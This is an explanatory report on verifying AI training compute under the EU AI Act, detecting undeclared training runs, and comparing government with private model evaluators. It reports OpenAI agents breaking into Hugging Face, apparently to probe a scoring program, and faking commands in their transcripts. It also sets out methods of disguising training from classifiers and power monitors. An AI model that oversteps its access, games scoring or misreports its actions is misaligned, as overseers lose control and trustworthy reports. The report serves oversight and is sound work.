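| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers | No |
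| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The rule on synthetic data can change the total a great deal. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating them would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a new model of the same size on the trillion tokens kept would take only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that counted only the training would omit more than three-quarters of the total.

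The exception for public data may create a loophole. If the developer published those 10 trillion tokens, it could apparently leave the 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP out of its figure, although the new model would be no less capable. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That reason is less convincing for a company that generated the data itself than for one that collects text from the internet.

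Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data from the training-compute count. They point out that the compute needed to produce each example depends on how many others the developer rejects, and that some datasets come from a dozen or more models whose owners publish no compute figures. The AI Act's recital includes such data, so the Commission had little freedom to exclude it.

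Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because a model has to generate many attempts to learn from. The study gives an extreme example in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The Commission's examples do not mention such attempts by name, but its general rule seems to cover them.

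The Commission is also stricter than the study on combined models. When a developer combines several models into one, the study suggests counting only the compute used to train the largest, so ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^25 FLOP in total. The study notes that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission includes the compute behind all the combined parameters.

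### The permitted error

The European Commission allows an estimate of training compute to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure, since developers often have to make it before training ends. An estimate meets this standard if it was that accurate in the developer's "best judgement". Developers should write down their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which an inspector can then compare with the final records.

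If a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 without exceeding the permitted error. The model may therefore be above the European threshold even though the developer has followed the guidelines. The same is true of any declared figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. An authority's decision in such a case depends on how it weighs incomplete evidence.

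The 30 per cent margin is narrower than the average difference of 1.4 times between the two methods, so a developer could be within the margin using one method and outside it using the other. The difference most likely comes from the utilisation figure. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples, which for Llama would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 44 per cent more than the design-based figure. An inspector should insist on measured utilisation when a model is near a threshold.

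Developers do not have to notify the AI Office of models below the threshold, so the office may have to ask for a borderline figure. Most developers of general-purpose models must still keep technical documentation on their computational resources and energy consumption and provide it on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Some developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model has systemic risk. An open model with training compute estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have no such documentation. Anyone can count its public parameters, but only the developer knows how many tokens it was trained on.

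A model just below the threshold can also cross it later, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the threshold with only 11 per cent more compute. Developers below the threshold should keep monitoring the total.

### Changes made by another company

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the company that modified it has to notify the Commission.

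For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second company cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modification that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the limit only if the company could not know or estimate the original figure.

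The inspector must check two figures in such a case, and the original developer holds the evidence for one of them. If the original developer overstated its compute, the second company could wrongly conclude that it had no new duties.

### The records an inspector would request

The formulas are simple enough to check on a pocket calculator. The harder part is confirming the numbers that go into them.

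| Record | What it shows | False statement it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs, which list the chips assigned to each job and for how long | Chip-hours for each stage of training | Too few chips, too short a run or a missing stage |
| Configuration files | Parameters, active experts, text length and number format | Too few active parameters, or a 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run |
| Data-loading records | Tokens processed, including repeats | Counting a dataset once when the model went through it many times |
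| Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training | The model's size and the number of training steps | A smaller model or a shorter run than the real one |
| Logs of synthetic data generation | All the tokens generated | Leaving out the discarded data |
| Cloud invoices and chip purchase records | The computing power the developer paid for | Chip-hours missing from the scheduler logs |
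| Electricity records | A rough check on chip-hours | A large amount of unrecorded chip time |

Repeated data can cause large errors in compute estimates. One model in the European Commission's worked examples trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. An estimate that multiplied the parameter count by the size of the dataset, without counting the repeats, would be 164 times too low.

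Checkpoints are useful because they record training progress. In the later part of its main run, Llama 3.1 405B processed about 16 million tokens per step. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 975,000 steps. If a developer with the same settings declared half as many tokens but had a checkpoint from step 900,000, either the declared token count or the checkpoint would have to be wrong. A developer could change the step number in a file, so an inspector should compare several checkpoints with the scheduler logs from the same dates.

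Electricity use gives a cruder check. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours would use up to about 22 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. A data centre that used several times as much during the training period might have been running other work, and the inspector could ask what it was.

The inspector will probably have to work with summaries. Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which makes a separate log for each chip unwieldy. They suggest accepting averages for the number of chips, utilisation and running time. Averages are easier to read but also easier to falsify, so an inspector could accept them at first and then request the full logs for a few days chosen at random.

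A developer that notifies the Commission before training starts has a plan but no scheduler logs or checkpoints. The same study recommends a first notification when the developer commits the chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. Without the later notifications, the Commission might check a plan that the developer had since changed.

Most of these records come from the developer, and the study acknowledges that comparing them would not detect outright fraud. A developer determined to lie could alter all of them consistently. But altering more records would require help from more employees and make a mistake more likely. Evidence from a cloud provider is stronger because another company holds it. The study says it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand this evidence, and notes that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. It suggests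 that developers instead ask their cloud providers to confirm the figures voluntarily.

### What a correct figure leaves out

Even an accurate compute figure does not show how capable a model is. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, however much compute was used to train it. The developer of a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, but must supply the evidence. The more serious problem is a model below the threshold that is more capable than its compute suggests.

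Distillation is one way to make such a model. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one and pass on some of the larger model's abilities. The compute that trained the larger model does not count, so the developer could correctly report a low figure for the small one.

Post-training can also add a lot of capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Post-training usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of in 2024 was 14 per cent. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went into post-training. They also describe an experiment in which specialised fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter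 model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original training compute. That test was narrow, however, and small models still seem worse at reasoning across different subjects.

A model can also perform better if it does more computation while answering, for example by working through a problem at length or trying several solutions. This test-time compute is not part of training compute. Erben and colleagues think that thresholds for developers should leave it out because a model's users decide how much of it to use. Two users could therefore get very different performance from the same model, even though its declared figure is the same for both.

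Training methods keep improving, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. A threshold that identified the most advanced models in 2023 will therefore miss some equally capable models trained later.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training instead of a larger pre-training run. OpenAI has not published the figures, but if the estimate is right, an authority that ranked the two models by compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch also expected later models to use more compute again, so the case doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

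Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these points, so they treat compute only as a first filter. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission would then have fewer figures to check. Its power to designate models below the threshold would also matter more, because more of the capable models would fall there.

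The weaker link between compute and capability also makes one check on declared figures less reliable. Because larger training runs usually produce better models, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that scores unusually well for its declared compute. The developer might have understated the figure, but it might also have used distillation or found a better training method. The inspector would have to check the training records to find out which.

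## Looking for training runs that were not declared

When a developer does not declare a training run, the authority has no submitted figures to recalculate. It has to look for other evidence of the run, such as cloud bills, chip purchases, electricity use and staff who know about it. Large runs leave plenty of evidence because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### How big a hidden run would be

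The chip-based formula gives the scale. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit format, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives the daily output of a cluster of 10,000 chips:

10,000 × 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The length of each run is the threshold divided by the daily output. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling and other equipment.

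| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 293 days | 8 years | 0.7 megawatts |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 293 days | 7 megawatts |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 70 megawatts |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10^26 FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough, so the estimate seems to be based on a slower chip. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so an authority that defined a "large" cluster by its number of chips would have to keep lowering that number.

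The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easier to police than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the American threshold within a few months takes tens of thousands of H100s, and few companies have that many. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. But a developer could reach the European threshold in ten months with 1,000 chips, which draw less than a megawatt, so the EU has many more places to look.

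### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so cloud providers' billing records are a natural place to start. Heim and colleagues note that customers can give a false name or address but would find it very hard to alter these records.

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for working out a customer's maximum compute from the records. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. Even if every chip constantly ran at its full 8-bit speed, which doesn't happen in practice, it would take about 1.4 million. A provider could therefore ignore any H100 customer that used less than 1.4 million hours, unless that customer was also using chips elsewhere.

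The provider also has to know who the customer is. Erben and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks like those banks use against money laundering. A provider would identify a company's ultimate owners and ask what the company needs the chips for. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had a limited version of this for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

A cloud provider would not usually know whether its customer had declared a run, so the authority would have to compare the provider's report with the notifications it had received. It would need only the customer's name, the chip-hours and the dates. Even these are commercially sensitive, since a competitor could use them to guess when the customer's next model was coming.

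The biggest gap is that many leading developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to compute that a company supplies to itself, but the authority would then again rely on what the developer reports about itself.

### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing. A customer with 10,000 chips might be training a model or running a finished one to answer users' questions (inference). Workload classification is working out which of these it is from how the chips behave.

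Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns, while little traffic goes to or from the internet. During inference, requests arrive from outside and the load changes with demand. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) have reached 95 per cent accuracy at recognising types of AI work on a university's computers. They warn that an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

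Those tests did not involve customers trying to hide. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to address this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

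They also invented 20 kinds of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each one. The classifier still recognised most of the training when tested on a disguise it had not seen before. It did worst on disguises designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked, recognising between 43 and 87 per cent of the training. Training that used several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it.

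The classifier has an advantage because training takes about three times as many operations as inference for the same number of tokens. The extra operations come from the backward pass. A developer can spread out the extra energy use or do less training, but cannot eliminate the difference. However, the largest machines tested had only eight chips, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a cluster of 10,000.

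A false-positive rate of 3 per cent would also cause trouble, because a cloud provider that checked 1,000 large jobs that were not training would flag about 30. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations with a classifier and following up doubtful cases. A flag from the classifier would then be a reason to ask questions, not proof that a customer had broken the law.

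The method also depends on genuine readings. A cloud customer normally cannot change what the provider's equipment records, but a developer that owns the data centre controls the software that reports the readings. Such a developer could train a model while sending the authority readings recorded earlier during inference.

### Registers of chips and data centres

An authority could map the large clusters in its territory to find developers that use their own chips. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Governments could also require owners to report large clusters and require chip sellers to report large sales.

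A more ambitious register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from factory to disposal. Ansari considers this practical because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. A chip's response time could also help to prove its location. Servers at known locations would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means that the chip must be nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

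A register shows how much computing power a company has but not how the company uses it. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP by using a tenth of them for a month. If it used the rest to answer users' questions, the run would be hard to notice in the company's total use. The register is more helpful for checking a company that claims to do no large-scale training but owns enough chips for it.

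A chip register would also miss chips bought before registration began, unless owners had to register those too. Companies would have to reveal how much they were investing and where, and a leak would give thieves and foreign intelligence services a list of targets. Ansari also reports a concern that an oppressive government could misuse the register to control who has access to computing power.

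### Satellites and power meters

If a company has not registered its data centre, satellite images can show the building, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Electricity data can reveal an unusually large user. These methods don't need the company's cooperation, but they only show that a large computing facility exists. They don't show whether it is training AI or running something else that uses a lot of power, such as climate simulations. Erben and colleagues would use this surveillance only as a last resort, for high-risk companies that an authority suspects of persistent fraud.

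A power meter at the site can show more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of training in power use. About once a second, the chips work hard on a batch of data and then use less power while they exchange results. Inference on many separate requests has no such regular rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for example when a chip overheats and slows the others down, so the detector tracks it over time with a method borrowed from sonar.

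In simulations, the detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Since a day has 288 five-minute periods, that rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every data centre. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. With a full day of readings, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, and its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 per cent. An authority watching 100 data centres would then have about one false alarm every ten days.

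In small experiments, training a model with that disguise also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. A developer that used it would therefore need more chips or more time, which would make the run easier to notice in other ways.

These results come from a simulated data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the detector at a real one. The detector also picks up any work with a similar rhythm, so an alarm would not prove that a company was training an AI model.

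More direct evidence comes from measuring a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. An outside probe's readings are harder to falsify than the chip's own because the operator does not control the probe. But somebody has to install it, protect it from tampering and probably monitor it on site. A meter where power enters the building would be much easier to manage but would give a less detailed signal.

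### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a run that no sensor would pick out, and could report one that used 1,000 chips as easily as one that used 100,000. Staff can also say what a group of chips was doing, whether the company discussed the legal threshold, and whether it changed its records.

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues want protection to cover employees of both AI developers and cloud providers, and they want secure channels for anonymous reports. They leave open whether the existing directive is enough.

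An engineer may know that a run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but not realise that anything was wrong, because they assume that the legal department notified the Commission. The authority can check its own list of notifications. It needs the employee to provide a detail that it can follow up, such as the name of a cluster or the dates of a job, so that it can demand the matching scheduler logs.

That demand can put the employee at risk. If only six people knew about a run, a precise question from the authority could reveal that one of them had talked. An investigator might have to protect the source by asking for records from several clusters, and would then see more confidential material than the case needs. An authority also cannot base its plans on whistleblowers, because it cannot know how many runs go unreported.

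### Logs and attestations from the chip

Several researchers have proposed building the check into the chip. In Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, which Ansari describes, software in the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Inspectors would later examine the logs from a sample of chips.

Sampling would make this practical even in a large data centre. Suppose a hidden run uses 10,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, and checking any one of those 10,000 would reveal it. An inspector who checks one chip at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing the run. With 44 random chips, the chance of missing it falls to 0.9^44, or about 1 per cent. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the inspector needs to check about 460 for the same confidence. The calculation works only if the company cannot influence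 the choice of chips or falsify their logs.

Belfield describes a simpler check, also based on Shavit's work. An auditor sends a coded challenge to a random chip, and if the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company reveals very little. But the auditor also could not tell secret training from heavy use of an ordinary chatbot.

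Attestation gives more detail. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can sign a statement about the software running on the chip. A developer could use it to prove a fact, such as that total compute stayed below a threshold, without showing anyone the model. Ansari reports that the versions on current AI chips do not work across several chips at once, so they cannot yet be used for frontier training.

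Chips could also count their own operations. One design needs fewer than 40,000 transistors for each security block, so even 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Such a counter would give the authority exactly the number the law requires. However, nobody has built a working prototype for this purpose, and the company that owns the chip would have plenty of time to look for a way around it.

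### Proof of training

A log shows that something ran on a chip, but an inspector may also want to know whether it was the run the developer described. Proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues, uses the checkpoints that developers save during training. The developer records these checkpoints and which data the model processed between them. A verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the first on the same data, and compares the result with the second.

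The verifier needs to repeat only part of the run. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, repeating 1 per cent would take 10^23 FLOP, or about seven hours on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Frontier developers have enough chips to do this, but most public authorities would have to borrow or rent them.

Shavit adapted the idea for regulators, who could compare the developer's records with the snapshots logged by the chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud followed in 2023 with a method for verifying which data a developer had used. Heim and colleagues point out that this method requires the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier, and that a fully private version was left for later work. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could avoid this disclosure, since it lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient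 for training at this scale and suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

Proof of training cannot reveal a hidden run by itself, because a developer could prove every detail of one run without disclosing another. The proof becomes useful when combined with a register of chips, because the developer can then account for its computing time job by job. If the developer owns 100,000 chips and can prove what 95,000 of them did, the inspector knows that 5,000 are still unaccounted for.

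### How ready the methods are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings for the methods most relevant to undeclared runs are below.

| Method | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Identity checks on large customers | Near-term | Providers do not coordinate |
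| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative customers, near-term with evasive ones | Little testing on large clusters |
| Chip registers and software-based location checks | Near-term | Need support from chip makers and governments |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough checks, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing can look similar |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
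| Attestation and proof of training | Requires research and development | No system that works for a whole frontier run |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against evasion or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested classifiers against evasion, in a study published in June, and Kimpson and colleagues published simulated false-alarm rates in October. Neither study changes the overall picture, because the first used small machines and the second did not use a real data centre.

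Chip-based methods will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If serious work had started in April 2026, the methods would be widely available between late 2031 and 2034. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 report on international AI agreements by Baker and colleagues, which treats built-in monitoring as one of six layers of verification so that a treaty would not have to depend on it alone.

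Unlike the other methods, physical inspection needs no new technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long used it to check nuclear materials. The obstacle for the European Commission is legal, since its powers over general-purpose models do not explicitly include entering a data centre.

### Split and decentralised runs

If a developer divided a run of 7 million chip-hours equally between five cloud providers, each would record only 1.4 million. To detect the full run, somebody would have to add up the hours across all five. The providers would need to share information or report to the same authority, and they would all need to recognise the same customer even if it used different company names.

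Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report how fast each customer uses compute, as well as the total. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for a week and then moves to another provider would stand out for its rate of use long before its total was large. Providers also measure the data going in and out of their clusters, which can show that machines elsewhere are working on the same job.

Splitting a run between countries adds a legal problem, because a provider in one country may not be allowed to give customer data to an authority in another. Ansari mentions European rules on data transfers to the United States as a particular complication. Two governments could therefore each hold half of the evidence and both conclude that the run was below the threshold.

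Decentralised training goes further by using many smaller sites connected over the ordinary internet. Training normally needs fast links because the chips exchange results often, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer. One run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent synchronisation makes the regular traffic that classifiers look for much harder to detect.

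By 2025, start-ups had used decentralised training for models with up to 10 billion parameters. According to the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. These runs were therefore probably far below the threshold. It is unclear whether decentralised training can keep up with the frontier, but if it does, authorities could no longer assume that a large run takes place in a large building.

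### Models built on another company's model

Modifying an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can become responsible for a modified model after using as little as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform that much computation in ten days, and a cluster of 1,000 in a little over three months. Cloud reports that start at 10^25 FLOP would not cover a modification of this size, so an authority would need to set a lower reporting level and handle many more harmless cases.

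If the original model is available to download, its developer may not know who is modifying it. Once the modified model is on the market, outsiders can test it for signs of its origin. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's compute from its performance, which could point to a company that has released a strong model without notifying anyone. As with declared models, a better training method could explain the performance just as well.

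A company can also hide a large model by keeping it internal and releasing only a smaller model distilled from it. Training the large model would still show up in chip-hours and power use, but it is unresolved whether the law covers a model that never leaves the company.

### The objection that monitoring goes too far

Critics object that such monitoring would expose much lawful activity to find a few hidden runs. Cloud customers include hospitals, banks and journalists, who have good reasons to keep their computing private from the government. Ansari also quotes the scholar Milton Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Others could reasonably call monitoring premature, since the best classifiers still make mistakes and the European threshold no longer picks out only the most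 advanced models.

Supporters reply that an authority does not need to watch everyone. Erben and colleagues describe an option where cloud providers keep identity records and the authority consults them only when it suspects a company of supplying a model illegally. Most customers would also fall far below any sensible reporting level. This is a good answer for hospitals and banks, but it helps less against a developer that nobody suspects, which is the kind monitoring is supposed to find.

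Belfield proposes that auditors receive detailed but anonymous reports from the largest data centres. An authority could compare these with the notifications it has received and ask for a name only if a large training run had no match. This would protect most customers' privacy and would not require prior suspicion. However, anonymity makes it harder to find runs split across several providers, because nobody can add up a customer's hours without knowing which entries belong to the same customer. Providers could use a shared code for each customer, but then somebody would have to keep a list linking the codes to names.

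## How government evaluators differ from private ones

Power readings and chip records can reveal a training run, but someone has to examine the model to find out what it can do. Government evaluators such as CAISI, the UK AISI and the AI Office do some of this work, and companies and non-profits do the rest. How much either kind of evaluator can learn depends on how much access the developer gives it.

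### Levels of access

In early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading commercial models mostly typed in questions and studied the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this "black-box" access was too limited. They wanted evaluators to have "white-box" access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and uses it. Evaluators now work with several levels of access, and can answer different questions with each.

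Any customer can use a model's public interface. If the model carries out a difficult hacking task, the tester has shown that it can, but a refusal proves much less, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and cannot tell from outside whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system, works on every type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns that companies can end this access by suspending researchers' accounts, or take legal action, often with no formal way to appeal.

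CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, which reveal more of their underlying ability but are also more dangerous to test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and the full text of that reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can help an evaluator find out why a model did something. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, researchers from two non-profits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included these traces. OpenAI had first thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an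 attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. But transcripts can be unreliable, and in about 7 per cent of these the agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run.

With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can train the model further. A developer may have taught a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge behind them, and a little extra training can make that knowledge accessible again. This test also shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

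An evaluator with access to the weights and internal signals can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Evaluators can do this without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any analysis they like on the developer's system but not copy the weights.

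Training records are the most useful for checking a compute threshold, because the weights alone don't show how many tokens the model processed. The records can also reveal whether the developer trained the model on the evaluator's test questions.

Finally, staff can explain what the records mean and which ones are missing. The METR and Redwood team spoke with nine researchers at OpenAI and asked how the company had put together the data it gave them. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out the gaps, the company supplied a fuller set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the same message board.

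Casper and colleagues want evaluators to publish the level of access they had. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a finding of "no dangerous capability" is based on an afternoon of prompting a chatbot or a month of testing with access to the model's weights.

### The two kinds of evaluator compared

| | Government evaluators | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The AI Office can demand records and model access; CAISI and the UK AISI rely on agreements | None, unless a law gives them a role |
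| Security clearances and threat intelligence | Cleared staff can use classified information | Only what a government chooses to share |
| Pay and staffing | Public pay scales; can borrow experts from other agencies | Can set their own pay, but teams are small |
| Speed | Formal requests can take months; testing by agreement is faster | Can start within weeks if the developer invites them |
| Funding | Public budgets | Outside funders, or fees from the developer |
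| Freedom to publish | Limited by secrecy laws and trade secrets | Limited by the contract with the developer |
| Main source of pressure | Ministers and changes of government | Developers, who can refuse further access |

In the Hugging Face case, private evaluators moved faster than the European Commission. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, the METR and Redwood team arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, and their report came out on 26 August. The Commission didn't send its detailed questions about the incidents until November. However, the researchers could start quickly only because OpenAI invited them, whereas the Commission could have insisted on answers from a company that refused.

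Neither kind of evaluator has many staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as they have in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The paper describes this as a rough first approximation, but the AI Office's evaluation unit has far fewer people, at 36. Public bodies also struggle to recruit because AI companies want the same researchers and can pay them far more. Private evaluators can set salaries more freely, but they compete for the same small group of people.

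Political pressure is a particular problem for government evaluators. In June 2025, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. According to NIST, CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect his directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. This can change which risks CAISI tests for, even if it doesn't change the result of any test. A private evaluator does not answer to a minister, although it may hesitate to publish something that would lose it access to the next model.

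### Testing for nuclear weapons knowledge

Some tests depend on facts that only a government holds. An evaluator has to know the right answer to judge whether a model's instructions for part of a nuclear weapon would work, and that answer may be classified. A private evaluator can test a model on published physics but cannot check the most dangerous details. It could employ people with security clearances, but the government would still decide who got a clearance and what they could see.

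The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming them in a secure environment. The NNSA then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons, and kept it at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

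This kind of classification is difficult. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a real nuclear researcher and someone trying to build a bomb may ask similar questions.

The NNSA and Anthropic could not simply test the classifier on real conversations, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

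In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80 out of 300, were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

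When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

These results measure how well a filter spots dangerous conversations. A capability threshold would depend on how much Claude knows about building a nuclear weapon, which the results don't measure. Anthropic did not publish what the NNSA found about that knowledge, and publishing it might be dangerous. Outsiders can check Anthropic's arithmetic, but they have to trust the NNSA's judgement about the model.

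### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce brings together several US agencies that hold secrets relevant to testing AI. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set it up in November 2024. Its members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, according to NIST, it had participants from more than ten agencies. Ten national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also joined the original taskforce (PNNL, 2024).

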